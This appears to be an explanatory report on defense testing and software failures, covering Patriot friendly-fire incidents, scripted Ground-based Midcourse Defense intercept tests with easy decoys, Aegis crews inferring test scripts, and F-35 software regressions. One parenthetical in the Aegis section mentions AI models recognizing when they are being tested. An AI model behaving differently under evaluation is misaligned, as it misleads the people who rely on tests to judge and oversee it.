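Ding also attributes the poorly performing IFF technology to Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor. In its public summary, the Defense Science Board blames the Mode 4 system without naming a company. IFF depends on equipment in the aircraft as well as the battery, and in the Tornado case the British found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working and that the fault was in the jet.

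Ding's choice of cases is also a problem. The same Patriots that shot down two friendly jets also engaged all nine ballistic missiles, apparently with success. To show that waterfall development causes accidents, Ding would need to compare accident rates among similar weapons developed in different ways. His one contrasting case is the Air Force software that planned flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and repaired an outage within 12 hours. But he acknowledges that this was a single mission and that the consequences of a software failure, such as an aircraft taking off with no tanker to refuel it, would have differed from those in his other cases. He adds that continuous changes without fixed requirements may be unsuitable for something as dangerous as nuclear command and control.

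He does not claim that late feedback was the only cause, and his argument is more convincing as an explanation of why operators start with a difficult job. The designers of the automatic mode gave Patriot crews few ways to intervene, and better training could only partly make up for that. The testing record also points to a problem that earlier feedback alone would not solve. Operational testers had found the risk to aircraft, but neither the software nor the training changed before the war.

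### Shootdowns in 2024 and 2026

Investigators have published much less about more recent incidents, and software did not necessarily cause them. On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable and that rushed training, failed equipment and miscommunication had all contributed. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reproduces, emphasizes a lack of opportunities for integrated training.

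The crews were also under strain. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the carrier group had entered the Red Sea only a week before the shootdown. It had launched its first attack on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, just hours before. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

Even less is known about the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six airmen ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026)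 relayed press reports, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) later stated this as fact.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gave no cause. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects the shootdown to AI, but neither official account mentions AI or a software fault. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the incident may have little in common with the Patriot shootdowns.

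On December 4, 2026, another American aircraft shot down an F-16 in the same region, and the pilot ejected. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the investigation is still under way. Two days after the crash, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting."

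## Tests arranged in advance: missile defense intercepts

The United States built the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) to stop a small number of long-range nuclear missiles, chiefly from North Korea. By the end of September 2025, it had hit its target in 12 of 20 intercept tests. Officials scripted these tests, choosing the target's launch time, path and decoys in advance and giving the interceptor's software data on the objects it would encounter. The tests leave out most of the surprise that Patriot crews faced in 2003, when they had about a minute to make sense of something unexpected. Engineers have good reasons for scripting tests, but doing so makes the hit rate a poor guide to how GMD would perform against an attack by a country that keeps its plans secret.

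### From launch to collision

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. According to the American Physical Society's report *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the missile's engines burn for only the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which is when GMD tries to hit it.

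Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars measure the missile's path so that computers can work out where an interceptor could meet it. In a test, the operators know roughly when to expect the target and where it will come from. Planners can also choose a path that suits the radars, or put a radio beacon on the target to make it easier to track.

An interceptor then launches from Alaska or California and releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with an infrared sensor and thrusters but no explosive. Planners can choose the speed and angle at which it meets the target, as well as the hour, which determines whether the target is in sunlight. A thin balloon decoy warms in sunlight and cools in shadow much faster than a heavy warhead, so a decoy that is easy to recognize by day may be harder to recognize at night.

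Next, the kill vehicle has to tell the warhead from the missile's empty last stage, loose debris and any decoys. A decoy can be as simple as a balloon, because light objects coast through space as fast as heavy ones. Wright (2019) explains in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, a study for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, that every object looks like a point of light until the last second or two. The kill vehicle measures each point's brightness at several infrared wavelengths and how it flickers, then compares the results with stored data. Test planners decide both what the decoys look like and what data the software has about them.

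By the time the kill vehicle can distinguish shapes, it is too late to change targets. Even an advanced design accelerating sideways at four times the acceleration of gravity would move only about 20 meters in the last second (½ × 4 × 9.8 × 1²), while the objects may be hundreds of meters apart. Planners can make the collision itself easier by spinning the warhead to keep it steady, because a tumbling warhead flickers and is harder to home in on.

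### The Homing Overlay Experiment

American interceptors originally carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to a missile to destroy it any other way. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the Army tried to destroy missiles by colliding with them. The first three attempts failed. The fourth, in June 1984, was the first successful "hit-to-kill" intercept, according to the Army's SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office.

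In 1993, four former Reagan administration officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon had rigged the 1984 test to deceive the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* relayed the allegation, and members of Congress asked GAO to investigate.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon had planned to make a near miss look like a hit, but only on the first two flights, so that Soviet leaders would think more highly of American missile defenses. The plan did not affect the result of either flight, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target, but data from the fourth flight showed a real collision. The interceptor had found the target with its own infrared sensor, without a homing beacon, and no explosive charge had destroyed the target.

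However, the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform, and it concluded that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test. Using a brighter target is a fair way to learn whether an interceptor can steer into a missile at all, but it made the hit weaker evidence that the sensor could find an ordinary warhead. Congress could not take this into account because the Pentagon had not told it about the enhancement or the deception plan.

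### Bright balloons and a beacon

The program that became GMD began flight tests in 1997. According to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, the program office aimed to hold an integrated test in 1999 and have a working defense by 2003, which left little time for a series of gradually harder tests.

In the first two flights, in 1997 and 1998, a kill vehicle flew past a group of objects and observed them without attempting an intercept. According to GAO (2002), the contractors, Boeing and TRW, reported that the sensor had some abnormalities in the 1997 flight but could detect distinguishing features in the objects. Wright says the two flights showed that the kill vehicle could not tell some of the objects from the mock warhead. Both statements may be true, since some objects were easier to distinguish than others. After considerable debate, the program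 manager reduced the number of decoys planned for the intercept tests, which did not include the ones that had proved difficult to distinguish.

The intercept tests from 1999 to 2002 used balloons that looked very different from the warhead. The table gives Wright's estimates of their infrared brightness, which draw on data from the 1997 flight.

| Object | Brightness compared with the mock warhead |
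|---|---|
| Balloon 2.2 meters across (1999–2000) | About 6 times |
| Balloon 1.7 meters across (2001–2002) | More than 3 times |
| Last stage of the target missile | About 3 times |
| Balloons 0.6 meters across (2002) | One-third to one-half |

The second figure follows from the first if the balloons had the same surface, because brightness is then proportional to area. The smaller balloon would be 6 × (1.7/2.2)² ≈ 3.6 times as bright as the warhead. Software given these figures in advance could identify the warhead by brightness alone. Although the two small balloons added in 2002 made the test look more complicated, they did little to make the warhead harder to identify.

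The system's dependence on advance data became apparent in July 2000, when a balloon did not inflate properly. "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect," said Ronald Kadish, who ran the missile defense program and was being filmed for television. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody found out how serious the problem was. In a real attack, the enemy would decide what the balloons looked like and could also disguise the warhead.

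In the early intercept tests, the target carried a beacon that helped a ground radar track it, because the program had no suitable radar of its own along that part of the route. Critics separately objected that an enemy would not put a beacon on its missile. Officials answered that the beacon only helped send the interceptor to the right area, where the kill vehicle had to find the target with its own sensor. If so, the collisions were evidence that the kill vehicle could home in on a target, but not that the radars could have guided the interceptor to the area without the beacon.

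According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), program officials told the agency that the early flights were experiments to reduce risk and did not prove how well the system would perform. Ghosroy, a member of GAO's review team, wrote to one of the members of Congress who had requested the review that GAO had decided not to answer their original questions and had produced a report heavily biased in favor of the contractors. His letter is a reason to read GAO's account of the 1997 flight with caution, though it has no bearing on how bright the balloons were in later tests.

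### Three failures, then harder tests

The government decided to deploy GMD in December 2002, after five hits in eight tests. The full record looks like this:

| Period | Tests | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002, before deployment | 8 | 5 |
| 2004–2008 | 5 | 3 |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

One hit is disputed. In September 2006, the kill vehicle struck the target a glancing blow that did not destroy the warhead. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops GMD, counts this as a success because the interceptor made contact. Wright does not, because the purpose of a collision is to destroy the warhead. His count would make the total 11.

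GMD's record is much worse than the Missile Defense Agency's overall record. In a fact sheet from about 2021, the agency reported 92 successes in 112 attempts since 2001, or 82 percent. That total also covers Aegis, the Patriot's PAC-3 missile and THAAD, which mostly face shorter-range and slower missiles.

Some tests failed even though they were scripted. The kill vehicles malfunctioned in January and December 2010, and in July 2013 the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. All three tests were supposed to include decoys, so the agency also lost three chances to learn how well GMD could recognize them. The three tests before these had no decoys either, because the agency left them out in 2006 and 2007 while it tried a new flight geometry, and in 2008 they did not deploy. GMD therefore completed no intercepts in the presence of decoys from 2003 to 2013.

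The system hit a target again in June 2014, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Missile Defense System Scores Hit in Test*. Video from the kill vehicle appears to show two decoys, but Wright found that the agency's report to Congress rated the difficulty of telling the objects apart as close to the minimum.

Later tests became harder in other ways. In May 2017, GMD hit an ICBM-class target for the first time. In March 2019, it fired two interceptors about 50 seconds apart at one such target, as Wasserbly reported in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In December 2023, according to Janes, the agency tested an interceptor without firing its third stage, which should allow it to hit targets over a wider range of distances. The interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile launched from an aircraft.

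The agency's director, Vice Admiral James Syring, said the 2017 test was realistic and replicated a threat that worried the agency (Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*). The target's range and speed supported his claim. However, the video shows only one decoy, which was much dimmer than the warhead, and a last stage that was much brighter than the warhead. The warhead was also spinning steadily. Early plans had called for tests against a tumbling warhead in 2001 and 2002, but the agency still had not held one by January 2019.

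Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, compared the decoys to "specks of sand" beside a bright warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposes much of the missile defense program, also quotes him as saying that GMD had never hit a target at night and that all but one of its intercept tests had taken place by day. Syring's successor, Lieutenant General Samuel Greaves, replied that the agency tests against the types of threats it expects adversaries to use. Outsiders cannot check his answer because the threat details are secret, but the published video supports Coyle's description of the decoys.

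### What 12 hits in 20 tests can show

Twelve hits in 20 tests is a success rate of 60 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could be quite different. The zero-failure formula does not apply to a record with misses. Instead, let *p* be the chance of a hit in each test. The chance of exactly *k* hits in 20 tests is

C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tests succeed. The lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the value of *p* at which 12 or more hits would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 36 percent. The upper end, at which 12 or fewer hits would be equally unlikely, is 81 percent. With 11 hits, the interval is 32 to 77 percent.

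Even the four consecutive hits since 2014 leave an upper bound of 53 percent on the failure rate. That bound is too low, because the count starts just after the last failure.

Like the zero-failure formula, these figures assume repeated trials under the same conditions, but the agency changed the interceptors, rockets and routes over 24 years. It also chose the test conditions, so the tests are not a random sample of possible attacks.

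The failures themselves show what is missing. In five of the eight, the interceptor broke down before the kill vehicle could engage the target. The kill vehicle got that far in 15 tests and hit in 12 of them. The chance of success is therefore roughly

chance of reaching the target area × chance of picking the right object × chance of hitting it.

The first factor was 15/20, or 75 percent, and the other two together were 12/15, or 80 percent. The middle factor should be close to 100 percent in tests with decoys that are easy to recognize. But if an enemy surrounds the warhead with nine balloons that look exactly like it, the kill vehicle can only pick one of the ten objects at random. The middle factor then falls to 10 percent, and the same interceptor's chance of success falls from 60 percent to 6 percent.

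Firing more interceptors helps much less in the second case. Four interceptors with a 60 percent chance each would have a 97 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.4⁴). With a 6 percent chance each, they would have a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.94⁴). Both figures assume that the interceptors fail independently, but kill vehicles with the same software and stored data might all steer toward the same balloon.

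The American Physical Society's panel considered attacks with one missile and with ten. If the defense had a 97 percent chance of stopping each missile, it would have about a 77 percent chance of stopping all ten. The panel argues that a defense against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, since a single warhead could kill a million people. A supporter of GMD can reasonably answer that stopping some missiles is better than stopping none, and that an enemy who is unsure of getting through may decide not to attack. The panel's study did not cover those questions.

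### When the crew can guess the script

A test can also give information to the people operating a weapon. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined operational tests of six weapons, including the Navy's Aegis system. GAO looked at tests on cruisers of the same class as the Vincennes, and found several ways in which the crews could work out what was coming:

- Aircraft dropped chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, and left the area before each test with electronic countermeasures. This revealed both the time and the direction of the attack.
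- The crews received intelligence notices before the tests.
- A list of test events gave the time to within six to eight hours and named the aircraft that would launch the target drones. From this the crew could work out the type of drone.
- Safety rules and the shape of the test range meant that the drones could come from only one predictable sector.

The crews could therefore "deduce the general direction, timing and type of the test threats." The Navy's own testers admitted it took no "mental magician" to know the direction.

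They argued that they could not collect proper measurements in the open sea, where drones could have come from any side. GAO replied that the Navy already had a system for controlling drones far out at sea, and that with live warheads it would need fewer instruments to tell whether a missile had succeeded. They also argued that warnings to the crew did not matter because Aegis could work automatically. That defense works for a test of the automatic mode, but it is weak when the crew decides whether to fire, as the crew of the Vincennes did three weeks before GAO's report came out.

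GAO found similar help in tests of other weapons. The Tomahawk cruise missile navigates by comparing the ground below with stored maps and pictures, and the testers used only those they already knew would work. They also telephoned the test range to find out the weather over the target. Pilots testing an infrared version of the Maverick missile received the position of a moving tank column to within a few kilometers. In all six programs it reviewed, GAO found significant limits on how hard the tests pushed the equipment, and it concluded that the results tended to be too favorable. GAO chose recent conventional weapons that had reached full production, so its findings do not necessarily apply to GMD.

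The kill vehicle's advance data has the same effect as the notices to the Aegis crews, except that the software receives the hint. (AI models that recognize when they are being tested raise a related problem.)

### Simulations and the flights behind them

Flight tests can cover only a tiny share of possible attacks. Suppose an attack can vary in six ways, such as the number of missiles, the type of decoy and the position of the sun, and each has three settings. That makes 3⁶, or 729, combinations. The agency held 20 intercept tests in 24 years. At that rate, trying each combination once would take about 875 years.

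It therefore relies on simulation, and says its flights serve partly to anchor its models to reality. But a few hits and misses are a weak check on a model. Suppose a simulation predicts a 90 percent chance of success. If that is right, four hits in a row would happen 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If the real chance is 80 percent, they would still happen 41 percent of the time, so the four hits since 2014 provide little evidence for one figure over the other.

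Engineers can learn much more by comparing a flight's measurements with the model's predictions. They can compare the strength of the radar echoes, the brightness of each object from moment to moment, when the kill vehicle selects its target, and how far from the aim point it strikes. One flight can provide thousands of these comparisons, and even a failed intercept may be useful. Engineers must record the predictions before the flight, since it is easy to adjust a model to fit a known result. Somebody outside the program should also judge whether the predictions match the measurements closely enough for the model's intended use.

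All of this checks the model only under conditions like those of the flight. A model may correctly predict the brightness of a round balloon and still be wrong about a tumbling warhead in a cloud of debris. The first collision in a salvo creates such a cloud, and the next interceptors have to see through it. In March 2026, DOT&E listed the models of this debris among those that had not yet been validated. It wanted the agency to fly intercepts against realistic targets before running the simulations that count as operational tests.

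The Navy had already learned that a simulation can be right about one step and wrong about another. In the 1980s, it tested Aegis radars at a site on land in New Jersey, and used simulation for the missile engagements. The operational test office reported an "excellent correlation" with tests at sea. When GAO made its own comparison, it found that this was not accurate for the engagement of targets, which was the most important part. (The F-35 program later had trouble with its own combat simulator.)

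Missile defense also lacks a simulation of the whole system. The agency was developing one, but removed its funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it the next year. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. Adversaries are developing missiles faster than the agency can produce targets and models to represent them. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because there were too few resources for future flights. The agency has since received full funding to replace one ship that collects test data and partial funding to replace a second.

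### Learning and certifying

The agency has good reasons to script many of its tests. An intercept scatters wreckage over a large area of ocean, and officials can clear ships and aircraft in time only if they know when and where the target will fly. A test can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the agency wants to learn something even from a failure. If one flight introduces a new rocket, a new kill vehicle and unfamiliar decoys, engineers may struggle to find out which one caused a miss.

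These arguments justify a test meant for learning. The planners ask a narrow question, such as whether the kill vehicle can steer into an object at a certain speed, and keep everything else simple. A steady, bright target helps, and a failure is an acceptable result.

A test to certify a weapon, by contrast, has to show whether it will work in the situations for which the military is buying it. The test conditions should come from an estimate of what the enemy can do, and failures must count against the weapon. The operators and software should have no more information than they would in war. The program described GMD's early flights as tests for learning, yet the government also relied on their record when it decided to deploy the system.

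Range safety does not require the defenders to know everything that the safety officers know. The planners could fix a corridor and a window of several hours, then let an outside group choose one of several sets of decoys without telling the operators or loading its exact description into the kill vehicle. The Air Force similarly gave pilots less help in later tests of the Maverick missile, after Pentagon officials complained that the pilots had known the test range too well. It moved the tests to Wisconsin, chose pilots who did not know the area, and had National Guard tank crews use Soviet tactics, though the pilots still received the tanks' approximate position.

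Nothing comparable has happened with GMD. Every year since 2022, the operational test office has reported that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. GMD did not attempt a live intercept in fiscal year 2025. In June 2025, a new radar in Alaska tracked an ICBM-like target, and GMD used the data to simulate an engagement.

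In its latest assessment, DOT&E says that GMD, supported by all its sensors, has demonstrated that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures." The American Physical Society says that nobody has shown any missile defense to be effective against realistic ICBM threats, and expects the capabilities of current American systems to remain low for the next 15 years. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the society's study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

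The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. DOT&E describes how GMD has performed in tests, while the physicists consider how it would perform against an enemy trying to defeat it. They disagree mainly about whether North Korea would use only simple countermeasures, and more hits on easily recognized targets cannot settle that question.

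## Software updates that break working functions: the F-35's mission software

GMD has averaged less than one intercept test a year. Test pilots can fly the F-35 fighter far more often, but its software changes every few months, and a new version can break functions that worked in an earlier one. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, reports that operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports against one version in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), many of them about functions that had worked before. By the end of that fiscal year, the US services had received 812 F-35s. About one in five had new computers whose software was not yet ready for combat.

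### How a change in one function breaks another

The F-35 carries one pilot and several sensors, including a radar and infrared cameras. Its mission software works out which measurements come from the same object, combines them, and shows the pilot a single symbol. It also compares the measurements with stored descriptions to suggest what the object is. When the pilot chooses a target, the software passes the target's position to a weapon and controls the release. Lockheed Martin (2026), which builds the jet, has also flight-tested an AI model that puts its own identification of a target on the pilot's display.

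These functions share data and computer time. Suppose programmers improve the radar so that it reports each target ten times a second instead of five. The software that combines the measurements now has more data to process and takes longer. The display software then runs too late, and the symbols freeze, even though its code hasn't changed and would still pass a test on its own.

Data can cause the same kind of trouble. If the new radar code reports an unknown altitude as zero, the weapon software may treat the target as being at sea level.

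With *n* functions, each can interact with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The number of pairs of functions that could interact grows faster than the number of functions. Ten functions make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Block 4, the F-35's current upgrade program, originally had 66 new capabilities. If each were a single function, they would make 2,145 pairs, not counting pairs that include the jet's existing functions, and a 67th would add 66 more. Some faults appear only when three functions interact, and 66 functions make 45,760 groups of three.

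Most pairs of functions never affect each other, and one flight can test many pairs. A mission that uses 20 functions covers 190 pairs, so covering all 2,145 would take at least 12 flights. The real number would be much higher, because two functions may conflict only when the computer is busy, when they run in a particular order, or after the computer has been running for hours, as the Patriot's had at Dhahran.

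Regression tests should therefore check that each function still works, run functions together under heavy loads and for long periods, and repeat the test for every fault that developers have repaired. They also have to cover six combinations of aircraft and computer, because the F-35 comes in three variants, for ordinary runways, short runways and aircraft carriers, and the fleet has two generations of mission computers. Every new function requires more tests, but the developers do not automatically get more time, aircraft or laboratories to run them.

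### Hundreds of jets before full production

Lockheed began producing the F-35 in 2006, and the initial operational test ended in September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, after 15 production lots. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the US services had received about 650 jets before Lockheed began delivering the model with new computers in July 2024. That was about a quarter of the 2,470 they planned to buy. By comparison, the Army had ordered only 146 Sergeant York guns before testing them realistically.

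GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) shows the effects of this concurrency. Lockheed has delivered every lot with "major variances," departures from the contract's specifications that it asks the government to accept. Jets have averaged about 40 each since the tenth lot, delivered in 2018. In March 2025, 475 of 830 different variances were still open, some after 15 years.

Program officials told GAO that the variances resulted largely from developing and producing the jet at the same time. Many were found in durability tests, in which parts cracked early or needed replacement before the required 8,000 flight hours. These were mostly hardware faults, so mechanics have to correct them one aircraft at a time. In June 2025 the program asked for more than $283 million, partly to correct some of the defects.

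The total cost is unclear. The program office kept information on costs, risks and repair plans in hundreds of separate documents. Officials said most variances were low risk but could not give GAO data to support this. The program can close a variance without repairing anything if it accepts the fault in return for a lower price or something else from Lockheed, so a fall in open variances does not necessarily mean the jets have improved. GAO recommended a central record, but it reported that the Pentagon replied in February 2026 that it would not set one up until it better understood the benefits.

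The program has also moved software functions to later versions. In 2018 it planned to deliver all 66 original Block 4 capabilities by 2026. By 2021 Block 4's estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion. In 2025 officials told GAO that they would finish delivering a smaller set of capabilities in 2031 at the earliest. They would drop some capabilities and postpone others, including those that need a more powerful engine.

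Postponing an unfinished function is better than giving it to pilots. But postponement makes the schedule look better than it is, because the program will have delivered less by 2031 than it originally promised for 2026. Officials acknowledged that the smaller program does not meet the original's intent.

### Thirteen iterations instead of three

Before releasing a version to squadrons, Lockheed sends test pilots a series of trial iterations. The pilots report faults, and the developers correct them in the next iteration. DOT&E compared the last three versions for jets with the older computers, known as Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2):

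| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First developmental flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | None by September 2025 |
| All planned capabilities delivered? | Yes | No | No |

The middle column shows a program meeting its release date by leaving out some of the planned content. Version 30R07 came out in the planned month even though it needed more than twice the planned number of iterations.

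In February 2024, however, the operational testers, a joint American, British and Australian team, halted tests of version 30R08 because of two critical Category I deficiencies and poor stability. If the software stops running properly, the pilot may have to restart the mission systems in flight, which could be very dangerous in combat. From March to May, the testers reported four more Category I deficiencies. Many of the new faults were in functions that had worked in earlier versions.

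Testers partly lifted the stop order in October 2024 and completed a test with one type of guided bomb. For most of the following year, they flew unfinished versions of the software to help the developers find faults. They wrote the year's 17 deficiency reports during this period, six of them in Category I. Full operational tests began only in September 2025, at a large exercise called Gray Flag.

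DOT&E blamed inadequate integration and regression testing. That conclusion is reasonable, because the developer's own tests should have caught most newly broken functions before the jets reached operational testers. But the number 17 does not show how often repairs broke something, because DOT&E did not publish the number of regressions or of changes. The testers also reported that the newest iteration was more stable.

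Repairs that create new faults can greatly lengthen this process. Suppose a version starts with 100 faults, developers repair every fault in each round, and each repair creates *r* new faults on average. After *k* rounds, the number left is

100 × *r*^*k*.

If one repair in five creates a new fault (*r* = 0.2), less than one fault remains after three rounds. If seven in ten do (*r* = 0.7), reaching that point takes 13 rounds, and the developers make about 333 repairs in total instead of 125. If every repair creates one new fault, they never finish.

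The two values of *r* are invented to match the planned and actual numbers of iterations, so they are not estimates for the F-35. Some of the faults in 30R08 may have been there from the start, and developers could not have repaired all of them in each round. Still, the model shows how a planner who allows for faults in the new functions, but not for those that repairs create, may expect three rounds and need many more.

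A shortage of aircraft made it harder to catch regressions early. The program had already fitted most of its developmental test jets with the next generation of computers, so operational testers had to help with the developmental testing of 30R08. In its report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E concluded that the program could not repair the software for the old computers while developing the software for the new ones.

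### New computers with combat functions switched off

The newer computers are part of Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion upgrade that also includes more memory and new cockpit displays. Many Block 4 capabilities depend on it. The first TR-3 software, 40R01, was supposed to do only what 30R07 already did on the older computers. The next version, 40R02, would add the functions of 30R08.

Moving working software to a faster computer can break it by changing the timing. A calculation that always finished second on the old machine may finish first on the new one, and another function may depend on the old order. The F-35's hardware was also immature. Test pilots found that the TR-3 software did not start up reliably, because of faults in both the software and the hardware, and had trouble with the radar and cockpit displays.

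Lockheed was supposed to deliver the first TR-3 jets in July 2023. The services refused to accept them because the software did not work well enough, but Lockheed kept building jets and parked the finished ones. Up to 110 were reportedly in storage, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

To make the software more stable, the program switched off some combat functions that TR-2 jets already had. This could help by reducing the number of functions that can interact and leaving more computer time for the rest. Switching off half of 20 functions, for example, cuts the number of possible pairs from 190 to 45. But the faults may return as developers switch the functions back on, so testers have to check the combinations again.

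The services began accepting jets with the reduced software in July 2024. Program officials told GAO that leaving more than 100 aircraft at the contractor's facilities had become too risky, and that pilots could at least use the jets for training. The government withheld about $5 million per jet until Lockheed met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked.

DOT&E reported that Lockheed had delivered 158 TR-3 jets by the end of September 2025, and that none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat. GAO's figure for May 2025 is higher, at 174, most likely because it includes jets for other countries.

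The program office had released 40R01 and 40R02 to squadrons even though it considered neither suitable for operational testing. DOT&E expects full operational tests of TR-3 to begin with the next version, 40R03. A squadron can therefore receive a new jet before operational testers have suitable software to test on it. This is an unusual form of concurrency, because the services already knew that the older jets could do more.

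Some news reports confused the two generations of software. DOT&E called 30R08 "predominantly unusable" for further operational tests during most of fiscal 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied the phrase to TR-3, as did Silver's *‘Predominantly Unusable’*. The difference matters because 30R08 is for the older TR-2 jets, which make up most of the fleet and do the fighting. DOT&E meant that testers could not use 30R08 for most of their planned tests, not that the jets could not fly. It was nearly as critical of the TR-3 software, 40R02, which it called unsuitable for full operational tests even though TR-3 was supposed to reproduce what TR-2 jets already did.

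### The program's replies and the war with Iran

When deliveries resumed, the program office and Lockheed emphasized training, telling Janes that the jets had "robust combat training capability." Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, then head of the program, said in Defense News' *Key tests for latest F-35s will begin in 2026* that all of the more than 100 TR-3 jets delivered by January 2025 had software that let pilots practice combat.

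In June 2025, AIN's *Lockheed Martin F-35 TR3 Upgrade Approaches Combat Capability* (2025) reported that Lockheed had completed its work on TR-3 except for validating the reliability of one unnamed combat capability. A year later, the newer jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. By then the Navy had also begun converting older jets from TR-2 to TR-3. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reported that a depot in North Carolina had finished the first conversions of the Marine Corps variant.

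Schmidt's successor came close to accepting DOT&E's diagnosis. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*, Masiello (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the program had been "trapped in a cycle where software complexity outpaced available integration and test capacity." He promised to expand that capacity and to release software on fixed dates.

DOT&E reported that no new combat capability reached the field in fiscal 2025. In 2026, however, Masiello told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the program had fielded 22 of the original Block 4 capabilities, seven of them in the previous year's upgrade, and would add six more that summer (*To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program*). Both statements could be true if the upgrade came out in the last three months of 2025, after the fiscal year ended. Masiello and DOT&E may also have counted different things as capabilities.

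He also told the senators that TR-3 was "not a degrader" of the fleet's readiness. But Air Force officials had told GAO that new jets with unfinished software contributed to the decline in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A jet counts as "mission capable" if it can do any one of its assigned missions, so a TR-3 jet could meet that standard without being ready for combat.

The strongest evidence in the program's favor comes from the war with Iran. F-35s flew in Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign of 2026, and Masiello cited the campaign as proof of the aircraft's maturity and combat performance. By late March, no F-35 had been lost to enemy action, although one had been hit by an Iranian surface-to-air missile and landed safely. An Israeli F-35 had shot down an Iranian jet.

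This is good evidence that the F-35 can survive and fight in defended airspace. It is little help in judging TR-3, because the American jets in combat almost certainly had the older computers. It is also little help in judging regressions, because pilots may have flown with an older software version, or with a later iteration of 30R08 than the ones testers rejected. The Aviationist cautioned that a proper assessment would need figures such as the number of missions flown, the share aborted, and the maintenance hours per flight hour.

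### Whether more frequent releases would help

The F-35 program calls its approach to Block 4 agile, which usually means releasing software in small steps and improving it with user feedback. Ding recommends a similar approach in *Machine Failing*, so the problems with 30R08 might seem to count against his argument.

Only the testers saw frequent changes, which makes this point weaker than it seems. They received a new iteration of 30R08 about every three and a half months, while squadrons with TR-2 jets waited more than three years after 30R07 for the next version. Pilots cannot say whether a function helps them in battle if they do not have it. The operational testers were users too, but they spent much of their time reporting that the software did not work properly.

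Ding's example of success, the flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, came from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that builds its own software. The unit's developers could fix an outage within hours, partly because the planners noticed it immediately and could see whether the fix worked.

An F-35 pilot, by contrast, may not discover that the software misidentifies a certain enemy radar until he encounters one. Testers may need specially equipped jets to check a repair. DOT&E estimates that the program has to provide 12 test aircraft to have eight available for most missions, and delays in funding and contracts have made that difficult. The airlift is good evidence for involving users, but a repair to a scheduling program is much easier to check than a repair to a fighter's targeting software.

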